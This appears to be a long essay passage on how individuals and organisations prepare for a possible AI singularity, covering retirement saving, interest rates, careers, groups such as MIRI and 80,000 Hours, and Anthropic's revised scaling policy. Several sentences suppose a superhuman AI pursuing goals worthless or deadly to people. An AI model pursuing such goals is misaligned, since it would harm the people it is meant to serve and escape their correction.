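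With the values in the table, whether to save also depends on how the probability of a singularity is divided among its possible outcomes. Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is an 80 percent chance of a singularity, including a 20 percent chance of extinction. Anna gives abundance 50 percent and falling wages 10 percent, so a saved dollar is worth 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.7, to her, and she should spend it. Ben gives abundance and falling wages 30 percent each, so a saved dollar is worth 1.5 to him, and he should save it even though he and Anna agree on the chance of a singularity.

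Someone who expects a singularity may have reason to save less, but should stop saving altogether only if nearly certain of abundance or extinction. The first thousand dollars of savings are worth much more than the hundredth thousand, because they may prevent a disaster. Suppose a woman would save 20 percent of her income if she were sure that savings would matter. Assume that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing, and that she will have no other income in old age. If she now sees only an even chance that savings will matter, her best savings rate falls to about 11 percent. At a one-in-four chance, it falls to about 6 percent.

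Some people who fear extinction argue that they should plan as if they will survive, since money is useful only if they do. This is a good reason not to run up debts they could never repay. But it doesn't show that they should save as much as someone who expects to live, because they can enjoy money they spend now whichever of the four futures occurs.

### Musk's advice

In January 2026 Elon Musk told listeners of the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk predicted AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 and humanoid robots would eventually outnumber people. He also predicted that everyone would have enough income to buy whatever they wanted and, within five years, access to better medical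 care than anyone can get now. He warned of social unrest and of a loss of meaning once people's jobs no longer mattered.

I Love Carolina's *Elon Musk's Bold Prediction* quotes Musk as saying that retirement savings would stop mattering "if any of the things that we've said are true". The word "any" is a mistake, because brilliant AI and billions of robots are as likely in a future where wages fall as in one with abundance for all, and savings would be worth most if wages fell. Musk's advice follows only if everyone shares the output, as he also predicts, and that depends on politics and ownership as well as engineering.

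Retirement scholars and wealth managers quickly objected, according to *Musk Says Retirement Saving May Soon Be Irrelevant* (2026). Wealth managers have a financial interest in saying so, because they earn fees on other people's savings, but nearly all other financial professionals also advise people to save. Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* pointed out that Musk had just fought in court for a pay package worth $139 billion. His wealth doesn't refute his forecast, but it means he wouldn't need retirement savings if he were wrong. In June the flotation of his company SpaceX made him the first trillionaire, and he was still saying that money would one day not matter (Rogelberg, 2026).

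Most of his listeners have far less room for error. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55 percent of American adults had saved enough to cover three months of expenses, and fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings. Someone in that position needs savings for a car repair or a lost job, either of which may well come before any singularity.

### The interest-rate relation

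Economists have a standard formula for when a person should save. It gives the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, at which someone is equally happy to spend a little more now or lend the money and spend it later:

r = δ + θg + m

Here δ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, and g is the growth rate of their spending. People who expect to be richer next year will get less out of an extra dollar then, and θ measures how strong this effect is. The yearly risk of death, m, matters because people can't spend money after they die.

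With δ = 1 percent, θ = 1, g = 2 percent and no risk of death, r is 3 percent. If growth rises to 10 percent, r rises to 11 percent. A 5 percent yearly risk of extinction adds 5 percentage points to r in either case. Faster growth and a higher risk of extinction both make people less willing to save, so lenders ask for a higher rate.

The formula also explains why Anna and Ben disagree. Anna expects her spending to grow by 10 percent a year, so a bond that pays 3 percent is a bad deal for her. Someone who expects to lose their wages and cut their spending by 5 percent a year has an r of −4 percent, so saving makes sense for them even at a small loss.

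*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies the relation to financial markets. If investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates should be high, whether they expected it to bring great wealth or extinction. Chow and colleagues report that the American 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and only 1.6 percent at the end of that year. They argue that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors are badly underestimating it.

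In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded that March, Halperin gave the 30-year rate as 2.75 percent, the highest in more than twenty years but still within the historical range. He attributed the rise mainly to central banks fighting inflation, and thought that AI companies' borrowing to build data centres had probably contributed. He took the rate as evidence against 30 percent growth arriving soon, but thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5 percent growth rather than 2 or 3.

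Interest rates can stay low even if investors think a singularity is possible. Suppose investors who would otherwise accept 3 percent come to think there is a 20 percent chance that a 30-year bond will be worthless to them when it pays out, because they will be either dead or so rich that the money makes no difference. The bond then has to pay 25 percent more in the futures where it still matters, which is only about 0.7 points a year over 30 years. A 10 percent chance adds about 0.35 points, which would be hard to detect among the other influences on interest rates. Even a 50 percent chance adds only about 2.3 points. Low rates therefore count against the view that nearly all investors are confident of a singularity, but an individual who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of one doesn't have to believe that the market is wrong.

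The relation itself also has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept, in a fuller version of their argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that rates might not rise if growth brought new goods that people were always eager to buy, or if people cared only about how their spending compared with their neighbours'. Uncertainty about growth also lowers r by half of θ² times the variance of growth, which is 2 percentage points if θ = 1 and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points.

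To test the relation, Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher real rates tended to come before higher growth. But the longest series, Britain's, starts in the mid-1980s and so covers fewer than two separate 20-year periods. Chow and colleagues therefore also used professional forecasts of inflation and growth from 89 countries, and again found that real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth. None of this evidence comes from an advanced economy growing at close to 30 percent a year.

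### Bond yields when new models come out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, an update of their July 2025 study, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) measured how the yields on American government bonds changed in the weeks before and after major AI model releases. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price. If a release made investors expect either much faster growth or extinction, the formula implies that yields should rise.

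In fact, long-term yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates gave a result this extreme about 4 percent of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13 percent, so the longer-lasting fall is less certain.

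They then divided the releases by whether the median date for AGI among forecasters on Metaculus had moved earlier or later. Metaculus defined AGI here as a single system that could pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and did not change significantly around the other 13. Share prices, including those of the chip maker Nvidia, showed no clear pattern in either group.

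Taken literally, the formula with θ = 2 implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by 0.098 points. Both are hard to believe. Thirty such releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. The 30-year real rate rose by more than a point over roughly the same period, so other factors must have outweighed any effect of the releases.

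The fall in yields has other possible explanations. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions whether investors were lowering their growth forecasts, and Andrews and Farboodi cite related work suggesting that AI might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to the first version of their study, found that yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run, and fell around releases of closed ones. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but their data can't show what investors think it will do. A saver therefore can't use the bond market to work out the probabilities of the four futures.

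### Saving for a share of the machines

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models the future in which wages fall. Maresca assumes that AI will one day do all human work and that the wages will go to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when this happens, and the exponent λ sets how strongly. A household with 10 percent more capital than average gets 10 percent more of the AI labour when λ is 1, and 21 percent more when λ is 2. When λ is 0, every household gets the same share.

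Maresca took the chance of transformative AI in each year from two forecasts, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus, and assumed that productivity would grow by 30 percent a year once it arrived. When λ is 0, people expect to be rich whatever they do, so they save less than before and even use up their capital in the first years. When λ is 1, they save about 80 percent of the economy's output. The one-year interest rate is then 9.85 percent with Cotra's dates and 16.34 percent with those from Metaculus, compared with about 3 percent when λ is 0. Lenders want a high rate because, unlike capital, the money they lend doesn't count towards their share of the AI labour.

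The households are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. They start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so none gets ahead, and all give up years of comfort. But if only one household stopped saving, it would fall behind.

Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects real people to react much less. Maresca also assumes that wealth decides who controls AI labour, though a government could distribute the income differently. The model is most useful for showing how much depends on this assumption. Two populations with the same AI forecast, one with λ at 0 and the other at 1, would behave as differently as the believers Fox described.

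Maresca has since found that interest rates could also fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a second paper, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20. Andrews and Farboodi explain that rates could fall if the gains go mainly to shareholders, because people who buy safe bonds may then expect to become poorer and so save more. Maresca says that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to Blockworks.

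Someone who is sure that transformative AI is coming might try to profit by betting that interest rates will rise. They could be right about the AI and still lose the bet. To profit, they also need other investors to change their minds while money is still useful.

### Long training and short forecasts

Training for a career is also a form of saving, since people give up income now to earn more later. Suppose a 24-year-old can start work immediately and earn a steady wage for 40 years, or train without pay for 8 years and then earn 60 percent more for 32 years. If nothing changes, training brings in about 51 years' worth of the basic wage instead of 40. Now suppose AI has a constant yearly chance of ending paid work in both jobs. At 3 percent a year, training is still better. At about 5 percent, which means an even chance within 14 years, the two choices are equal. Above that, starting work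 immediately is better.

A student already halfway through the course has only four unpaid years left and should finish unless the yearly chance is above about 11 percent. Someone who expects an early singularity can therefore be right not to start a long course but wrong to drop out of one. Shorter courses are less exposed to this risk. A two-year course that raises pay by 15 percent is worth taking unless the yearly chance is above about 6 percent.

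AI won't affect every job at once. Musk thinks AI could already do half or more of the work that doesn't involve "shaping atoms", which would favour training as an electrician over training as an accountant. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about hospitals suggests that a doctor's job might last for many years after a machine could do most of it. The possibility that wages will fall is another reason to earn early, because people can turn wages into capital only while they still earn them.

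People who choose their work mainly to influence how the singularity goes need to judge a long course by whether they will finish in time to be useful, not by its effect on their pay. Ord guessed that about half of the people whose best project takes five to ten years should stay with it.

Fox asked whether such work could also make sense for someone who cares only about themselves. He thought it could if the singularity would be either wonderful or fatal, a small group of researchers had a good chance of deciding which, and ordinary investments were likely to become meaningless, a combination he called "a very long shot". Even under those conditions, a selfish person could leave the work to others and enjoy the same result.

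## How do organisations that offer preparation relate to the forecasts?

A student who finishes a long course risks a few years' income on a forecast. An organisation that prepares other people for a singularity also has staff to pay, donors or customers to keep, and a public record of what it expected. The harm from a wrong forecast depends on what the organisation offers. A five-day course for managers can be just as useful if AGI arrives in 2060, but a treaty to delay superintelligence until 2040 achieves nothing if superintelligence wouldn't have come before then.

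### Courses that need no date

Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private space flight, got the idea for Singularity University while reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. He proposed it to Kurzweil over dinner in 2008, and the two launched it the following year with support from NASA and Google. It is not an accredited university. It began as a nonprofit with a ten-week summer programme on using technology to address global problems, and became a for-profit company in 2013.

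Singularity University's main product is now a five-day course in California for senior executives, founders and policymakers. *The Singularity Executive Program* gives the price as $15,900 per person, excluding travel and hotel, and the maximum group size as 120, so a full group paying that price would bring in about $1.9 million. The sessions cover AI, energy, food, finance and space technology, and a workshop on the last day covers what to do on Monday. MIT Technology Review (2017) quoted one participant, an IT manager at the World Bank who had been Moldova's chief information officer. She thought Singularity University faced up to new technology in a way that governments generally wouldn't.

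The course doesn't depend on Kurzweil's date of 2045. Singularity University defines a singularity as any technological breakthrough, past or future, whose far-reaching effects people cannot fully understand when it happens. The printing press would probably qualify. By this definition, there have already been several singularities and there will almost certainly be another, so a failed forecast of superhuman machines can't discredit a company that sells preparation for singularities.

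Singularity University's *Education for exponential times* makes one large prediction, citing Kurzweil, that the next 100 years will hold 20,000 years of technological change. The total would be close to that if the pace doubled every decade. Ten years each at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times today's pace add up to 20,460 years of change at today's pace. About half of it would come in the last decade, and only 20 years' worth in the first. If the pace doubled every twenty years instead, the century would hold only 1,240 years of change, but the first decade would still hold 20. A manager planning for the next few years can therefore ignore the 20,000-year figure.

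Singularity University's troubles have come from financial problems and alleged misconduct, not from missed forecasts. In November 2019, Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* reported that the company's chief executive, Rob Nail, was leaving and that about 60 people would be laid off, according to someone familiar with the matter. The company had lost an annual grant from Google and faced allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination. Its summer programme, once free to students, had become a $30,000 course.

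In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, Nail (2018) had disputed an earlier article on the same subject. He wrote that Google had reduced its support because Singularity University had decided to redesign the programme, and that 14 people had lost their jobs because of the redesign, not because of Google. He added that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organisation, and that outside audits had repeatedly confirmed that its employment practices complied with the rules. Early in 2021 a group owned by the company, which teaches leaders to anticipate disruption, held a mostly maskless event in Santa Monica against a local stay-at-home order, and COVID-19 spread among the guests.

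There is little evidence that the courses work. The course's page gives 92 percent as the share of participants who report a positive effect on their lives or careers, but another of the company's pages gives the same figure as the share of alumni who recommend the course. Even if both figures are right, they measure satisfaction, and nobody has compared participants with similar managers who did not attend. The courses may well help a manager notice new technology earlier, but despite the name, five days probably do not prepare a company for an intelligence explosion.

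### From haste to a halt

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began with a deadline rather than a prediction. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wanted to build a smarter-than-human AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he estimated that someone had to build the AI by 2010 for it to arrive before nanotechnology did.

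In a message titled *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan to "spark the creation of an AI industry". Programmers around the world would first develop an open-source design for AI, as they had developed the Linux operating system. Companies would then use it for tools that made software cheaper to write, and their profits would pay for better AI. With the industry's help, a small team would build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly. A nonprofit institute would pay for the early work, and Yudkowsky hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually become its main donors.

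He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed, and thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China. A few months earlier, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had described how he hoped things would go. In that scenario, the institute would announce in July 2007 that it was testing an AI, in a press release that never used the word "singularity".

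Hurrying made sense if nanotechnology was about to become deadly and a superhuman mind would put things right. The plan's weakness was that the seed AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and everyone's future would then depend on its decision. Yudkowsky later concluded that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still pursue a goal that was worthless or deadly to them. That removed the reason to hurry, because a badly designed AI would itself be a catastrophe, and the institute turned to research on making such machines safe.

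The institute changed its methods before it changed its aim. When it opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. He now thought a private team might be able to build the seed AI without an industry's help. At the end of 2012 the institute sold its name and its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and soon became MIRI. Yudkowsky says on his website that "singularity" had picked up "unsavory connotations" and that his work had little to do with Moore's law, so readers should forget the word.

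MIRI changed course again in 2023 because its staff had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It made policy and public communication its priorities, though it continued to support some technical research. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI was now asking for some of the strictest regulation anyone has proposed, a little over two decades after its founder had planned to evade regulation.

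MIRI's present position depends less on when superhuman AI arrives than on whether people learn to align it before somebody builds it. Like the hospital in the encryption example, MIRI has to compare two lengths of time. If alignment takes fifty years, AI in 2030 and AI in 2060 both come too early, so MIRI can accept most revisions to the forecasts without changing its advice. That advice depends more on how hard alignment is. If alignment turned out to be moderately easy, a long worldwide halt would delay useful technology by decades for little extra safety.

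### Acting on a serious possibility

Forethought is a research nonprofit that publishes its work for free, mainly for researchers and policymakers. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* opens by claiming "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. It recommends preparing for many problems at once. Some of the measures, such as letting civil servants use better software, would be worth taking even without an intelligence explosion, so the case for them depends little on when one happens.

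Forethought also published Ord's *Broad Timelines*, in which the 80 percent range for transformative AI ends a century from now. That range would be awkward for an organisation that expected the event in a particular year, but it suits one that only needs the event to be reasonably likely. This stance is vague, however, because a reader can't tell how far the chance would have to fall before it stopped being serious.

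80,000 Hours, which grew out of the effective altruism movement, gives free careers advice to people who want to do as much good as possible. It had ranked AI first among the world's problems since 2016 but also covered many others, including pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its new effort into helping AGI go well, because it thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030.

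80,000 Hours acknowledged in its announcement that it would do little or no research on careers unconnected with AI, and that the problems it dropped would become more neglected. It kept its old articles online and went ahead with a general careers book, partly because the text was nearly ready. One reader was "deeply saddened" and wanted the AI work to have a separate name, because a newer project couldn't easily replace the trust 80,000 Hours had built over thirteen years. The reader added that if AGI was five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. A staff member replied that a separate site was still possible, but that the main decision was how to use the people and website they already had.

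In January 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade" in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), but kept the same strategy. In a footnote, the organisation says it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and gives neither period a probability above 50%. This leaves open whether it considers AGI by 2035 more likely than not.

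An organisation can reasonably change its forecast without changing its strategy. Suppose that a year of work on AI careers does five times as much good as a year of general careers advice if AGI arrives by 2035, and half as much if it doesn't. Focusing on AI is then better as long as the chance of AGI by 2035 is above about 11 percent, so a charity that lowers its estimate from 60 percent to 40 percent has no reason to change its strategy.

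The new wording, "within the next decade", is harder to check than "by 2030", though, because it has no fixed deadline and later readers will take it to mean a later date. The old predictions that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away had the same problem. The footnote is easier to check than the sentence it explains because it gives years.

### Putting the year in the title

The AI Futures Project has taken the opposite approach. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it after writing a well-known 2021 essay that described the years up to 2026. He had meant to continue to AGI but "chickened out", he said when introducing *AI 2027*, the project's scenario. The scenario was the group's best guess, and Kokotajlo said they were "highly uncertain". The project gives its work away. The wiki profile *AI Futures Project* lists the group's income as donations and grants, including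 $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports AI safety.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The group therefore asks for less than MIRI, which wants development to stop until people understand what they are building.

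The group's default date has moved from 2027 in the first scenario to 2030 in the second. Both scenarios are stories, so neither date is a full forecast with probabilities, but the change does show that the group now tells a slower story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits Kokotajlo with "eerie accuracy" from 2021 to 2025. That praise deserves somewhat less weight because the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*. But readers can check the 2021 essay against events themselves, because it claims more than that AI might soon become important.

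A plan tied to a year is useful only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive within a certain range of years. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, a delay until 2040 gains ten years. If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, the two governments had about two years from publication to reach an agreement, and negotiating one might take longer. If it would otherwise arrive in 2045, the delay gains nothing.

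*Plan A* postpones superintelligence, but its scenario involves very fast change. Its economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite negotiated limits on AI and robots. That is about 70 percent a year for ten years, compared with about 3 percent now. People in the scenario still have to live through what most forecasters would call transformative AI.

Readers have mostly criticised the politics of *Plan A*. One commenter on the announcement thought that it assumed political leaders would accept the AI safety community's view of AI and China by 2028. The same commenter asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario, since it has the legal means and a takeover would be popular. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, another reader doubted that the scenario could persuade policymakers, because they don't know or care what some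 of its stranger ideas mean. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) repeated that *Plan A* is a proposal, not a prediction. That answers the charge of bad forecasting, but governments would still have to be able to carry out the proposal in the time available. The group calls *Plan A* the least bad plan it knows of, and plausible enough to aim for.

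| The work depends on | Examples | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, *AI 2040: Plan A* | Other people can check it, and everyone knows how much time is left | It may come too early or too late, and a missed date may discredit good advice |
| A serious possibility | Forethought, 80,000 Hours, MIRI | It survives moderate changes in the forecasts | No failed forecast may ever seem bad enough to stop for |
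| No particular forecast | Singularity University | It is of some use in most futures | It may do little for the future its name refers to |

MIRI needs a further belief besides the serious possibility of superhuman AI, namely that alignment is very hard.

### What would make them stop?

80,000 Hours addressed this question under its own heading in 2025. It said that it would have "a reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach and that it was planning to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it didn't name any. A reader, untanglerfish, asked it to commit in advance, for example to returning to its original range of causes if AI investment fell below a stated amount or if models failed a stated test by 2030.

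A test of ability would be a better sign than investment, because a financial crisis could reduce investment while research continued. The choice of date also matters. Suppose that in early 2025 the charity in the invented example considered two views equally likely. On the first view, there is an 80 percent chance of AGI by early 2035, spread evenly over the ten years. On the second, AGI won't come for many decades. The charity would then put the chance of AGI by early 2035 at 40 percent. If five years pass without AGI, that chance falls to 25 percent, because the first view is now less likely and less time is left. It doesn't fall below the 11 percent threshold until 2033.

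A charity with these beliefs could reasonably keep working on AI for three years after "AGI by 2030" had failed. But an outsider would find it hard to tell this charity from one that would never stop. If it had published the calculation in 2025, everyone could hold it to stopping in 2033, or earlier if progress slowed.

The other organisations leave the question more open. MIRI wants the halt to last until people's understanding of smarter-than-human AI has drastically changed and developers can keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. This is a condition for ending the halt, not for closing MIRI, and it would be hard to tell exactly when it had been met. After finishing *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project wrote that it would answer its critics first and wasn't sure what it would do after that, but it gave no condition for closing.

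Organisations have ordinary reasons to avoid setting a condition for closing. Staff want secure jobs, donors dislike supporting something that may soon shut, and a skilled team takes years to rebuild if the closure was a mistake. A rule for changing direction would therefore be easier to keep than a rule for closing. When molecular nanotechnology failed to arrive, the Foresight Institute changed direction without any such rule.

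### Do they profit from alarm?

Many people suspect that those who warn about a singularity exaggerate because warnings bring in money. Singularity University sells courses, so it gains when executives feel they are falling behind. The research groups depend on donors. Yudkowsky noted in 2000 that even charities that ask the public for small gifts typically get 80 percent of their money from a few large donors. According to a summary posted with the end-of-year update from MIRI (2024), the organisation had about two years of reserves and its future funding was uncertain.

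Funding can distort this field even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a hundred researchers study the danger of AI and reach different conclusions. If donors who fear AI fund only the alarmed ones, those are the ones who will still be working on it ten years later, and an outsider who surveys the specialists will hear more alarm than the evidence supports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has distributed $141 million since 2019, most of it from Jaan Tallinn's fortune, so one donor's judgement can affect which groups survive.

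The same reasoning applies to people who see little danger. An AI company's staff own shares in it, and employees who think the work is too dangerous tend to leave. The sums are far larger than the grants. Money is therefore a reason to discount what both sides say, but it doesn't show which side is right.

Some of the groups' behaviour also counts against the suspicion. 80,000 Hours announced that AGI was probably further away than it had said, and the AI Futures Project moved its default date from 2027 to 2030. Neither would have had a reason to do this if it wanted only to frighten people. MIRI stopped prioritising the technical work it was known for and took up a demand that many people in the industry reject. This evidence is modest, because none of these changes made the organisation unnecessary. The evidence would be stronger if a group reported something that weakened the case for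 its own work, such as finding that alignment was easier than it had thought.

### Is it a religion?

Critics sometimes call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", and parts of *The Plan to Singularity* help explain the label. Yudkowsky wrote of "Transcendence", a "Last Program" and humanity's victory, and said he intended to spend his life bringing about that future. The movement also promises either salvation or destruction within its members' lifetimes.

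A resemblance of this kind is weak evidence about whether the belief is true. People who warned of nuclear war also spoke of the end of the world, and the weapons were real. Whether r is above 1 depends on facts about research, not on whether some of the people who care about those facts sound like preachers.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about how people hold a belief. When the world didn't end in October 1844, some Millerites moved the event to heaven, where nobody could check it. A group that expects a singularity could do something similar by redefining AGI or by always placing the event ten years away. 80,000 Hours' new wording carries a little of that risk, but the organisation changed its forecast four years before the old one could have failed, whereas those Millerites reinterpreted theirs afterwards. Yudkowsky changed far more than a date when he came to regard what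 he had planned to build as the main danger. Converts also reverse their views, so this doesn't prove that he reasoned well, but it counts against the idea that the doctrine can't be revised.

### Did the warnings help start the race?

The most damaging charge is that people who wanted to prepare for superintelligence helped bring it closer. In 2000, Yudkowsky planned to speed up its arrival, with an AI industry, rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. None of the plan's technical proposals led to today's systems, which came from neural networks trained on large amounts of data, so any effect it had came from persuading people.

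There is some evidence of such an effect. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit in 2006, and Thiel later became an early investor in DeepMind, one of the first companies to aim openly at AGI. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. A tweet is not a careful history, and Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a critic who considers OpenAI a danger to everyone, but he was in a position to know what influenced OpenAI's founders.

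The usual reply, that the race would have happened anyway, is probably right about the race as a whole. Faster chips and large collections of text and images were arriving for other reasons, and any company that noticed what neural networks could do with them had a commercial motive to build more. The reply is less convincing about when the race began, since a few determined founders with money can bring a technology forward by years. A full defence would have to show that the early warnings produced enough safety research to make up for the time lost, and nobody has measured either the research or the time.

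The charge applies to present work too. A scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027 may frighten a government into regulating AI or tempt it to try to build superintelligence first. Careers advice can lead able people to work at AI companies, and 80,000 Hours itself gives such work as an example of a role in which a person could do a lot of harm by accident. It says people in these roles need to be especially careful to keep asking whether their work does good. That leaves much of the responsibility for judging the work to individual employees, who also have salaries and colleagues to think about.

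In 2000, Yudkowsky considered whether to keep quiet about the singularity for fear of causing a panic. He decided there was little point in toning down the message, because "if we don't spread it, someone else will". Vinge had used the same reasoning to dismiss a ban on superhuman AI, and a developer can use it to justify building such an AI. In each case, the argument depends on the claim that someone else would have acted just as soon. If others would have taken five years longer, people have five fewer years to prepare.

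## Have the plans of AI developers and governments held when tested?

Since 2023, leading AI companies have promised in writing that if a model becomes able to do something dangerous, they will add safeguards before going further, or stop, rather than press on just because a rival would. These conditional plans, like the homeowner's flood boards, suit an event of unknown date because nobody has to forecast the year. Some of them were tested in 2026.

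### Why such promises are hard to keep

A company that keeps a promise to stop training a model loses revenue, and perhaps its lead, to its rivals. It made the promise when that loss was distant and might never come. A homeowner who boards up her windows before a storm loses only an hour, and her neighbours gain nothing by it.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger sign will trigger its promised pause, and that pausing would lose it 50 units of value. The promise then loses it 5 units on average, so it is worth making if it gains the company 8 units in trust from staff, customers and lawmakers. Suppose also that breaking the promise would lose it 20 units in trust. If the sign appears, a company that cares only about these sums will refuse to pause, because it would lose 20 units instead of 50. It would do better still to withdraw the promise before the sign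 appears, once the chance of having to pause passes 40 percent, because keeping the promise would then lose it more than 20 units on average. We should therefore expect companies to rewrite such promises as the danger gets close.

If every rival had to pause too, the pause might cost only 10, and the company would keep its promise. The example leaves out people who keep promises at a loss, and the possibility that pausing would save the company from a disaster of its own.

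A pause of a given length also forgoes more progress as the pace increases. At the recent pace, a two-week pause forgoes about a tenth of a doubling in software efficiency. The same pause would forgo a full doubling by the ninth doubling in the calculation by Chan and colleagues.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its models could do little more than chat. In a post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not yet exist. Each AI Safety Level specified the safeguards a model needed once it had a certain ability. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in later.

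According to PC Gamer, Anthropic originally said that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company scaled up its models faster than it could follow its safety procedures.

The lower levels of the developers' safety policies worked. Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, including programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with weapons, and found the burden reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first one. Anthropic's safeguards are good evidence that a company will keep a conditional promise when the burden is manageable.

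Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they end.
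- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that each threshold would persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too. American policy had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone.** A RAND report on protecting models from theft calls its strictest standard, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

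The post explains all this at length without using the word "pause". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes.

Bratman holds that a planner who learns that an action has become impossible must reconsider. The third reason does not meet this condition, because only the safeguards had come to look impossible. The old policy called for a pause in exactly that situation, and pausing was still possible, though it would have hurt the company. Anthropic's better argument is that a pause by one careful company achieves little if less careful ones carry on. But that was equally true in 2023, when the plan relied on the company's mistaken forecast that governments would be ready to help by the time the higher levels mattered.

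Anthropic changed the policy "before we reach these higher levels", as the invented company would once the chance of having to pause passed 40 percent. An honest company correcting an unrealistic promise would do the same, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. That goes too far, given what happened with level 3, but it is reasonable to be wary of promises that a company can revise alone.

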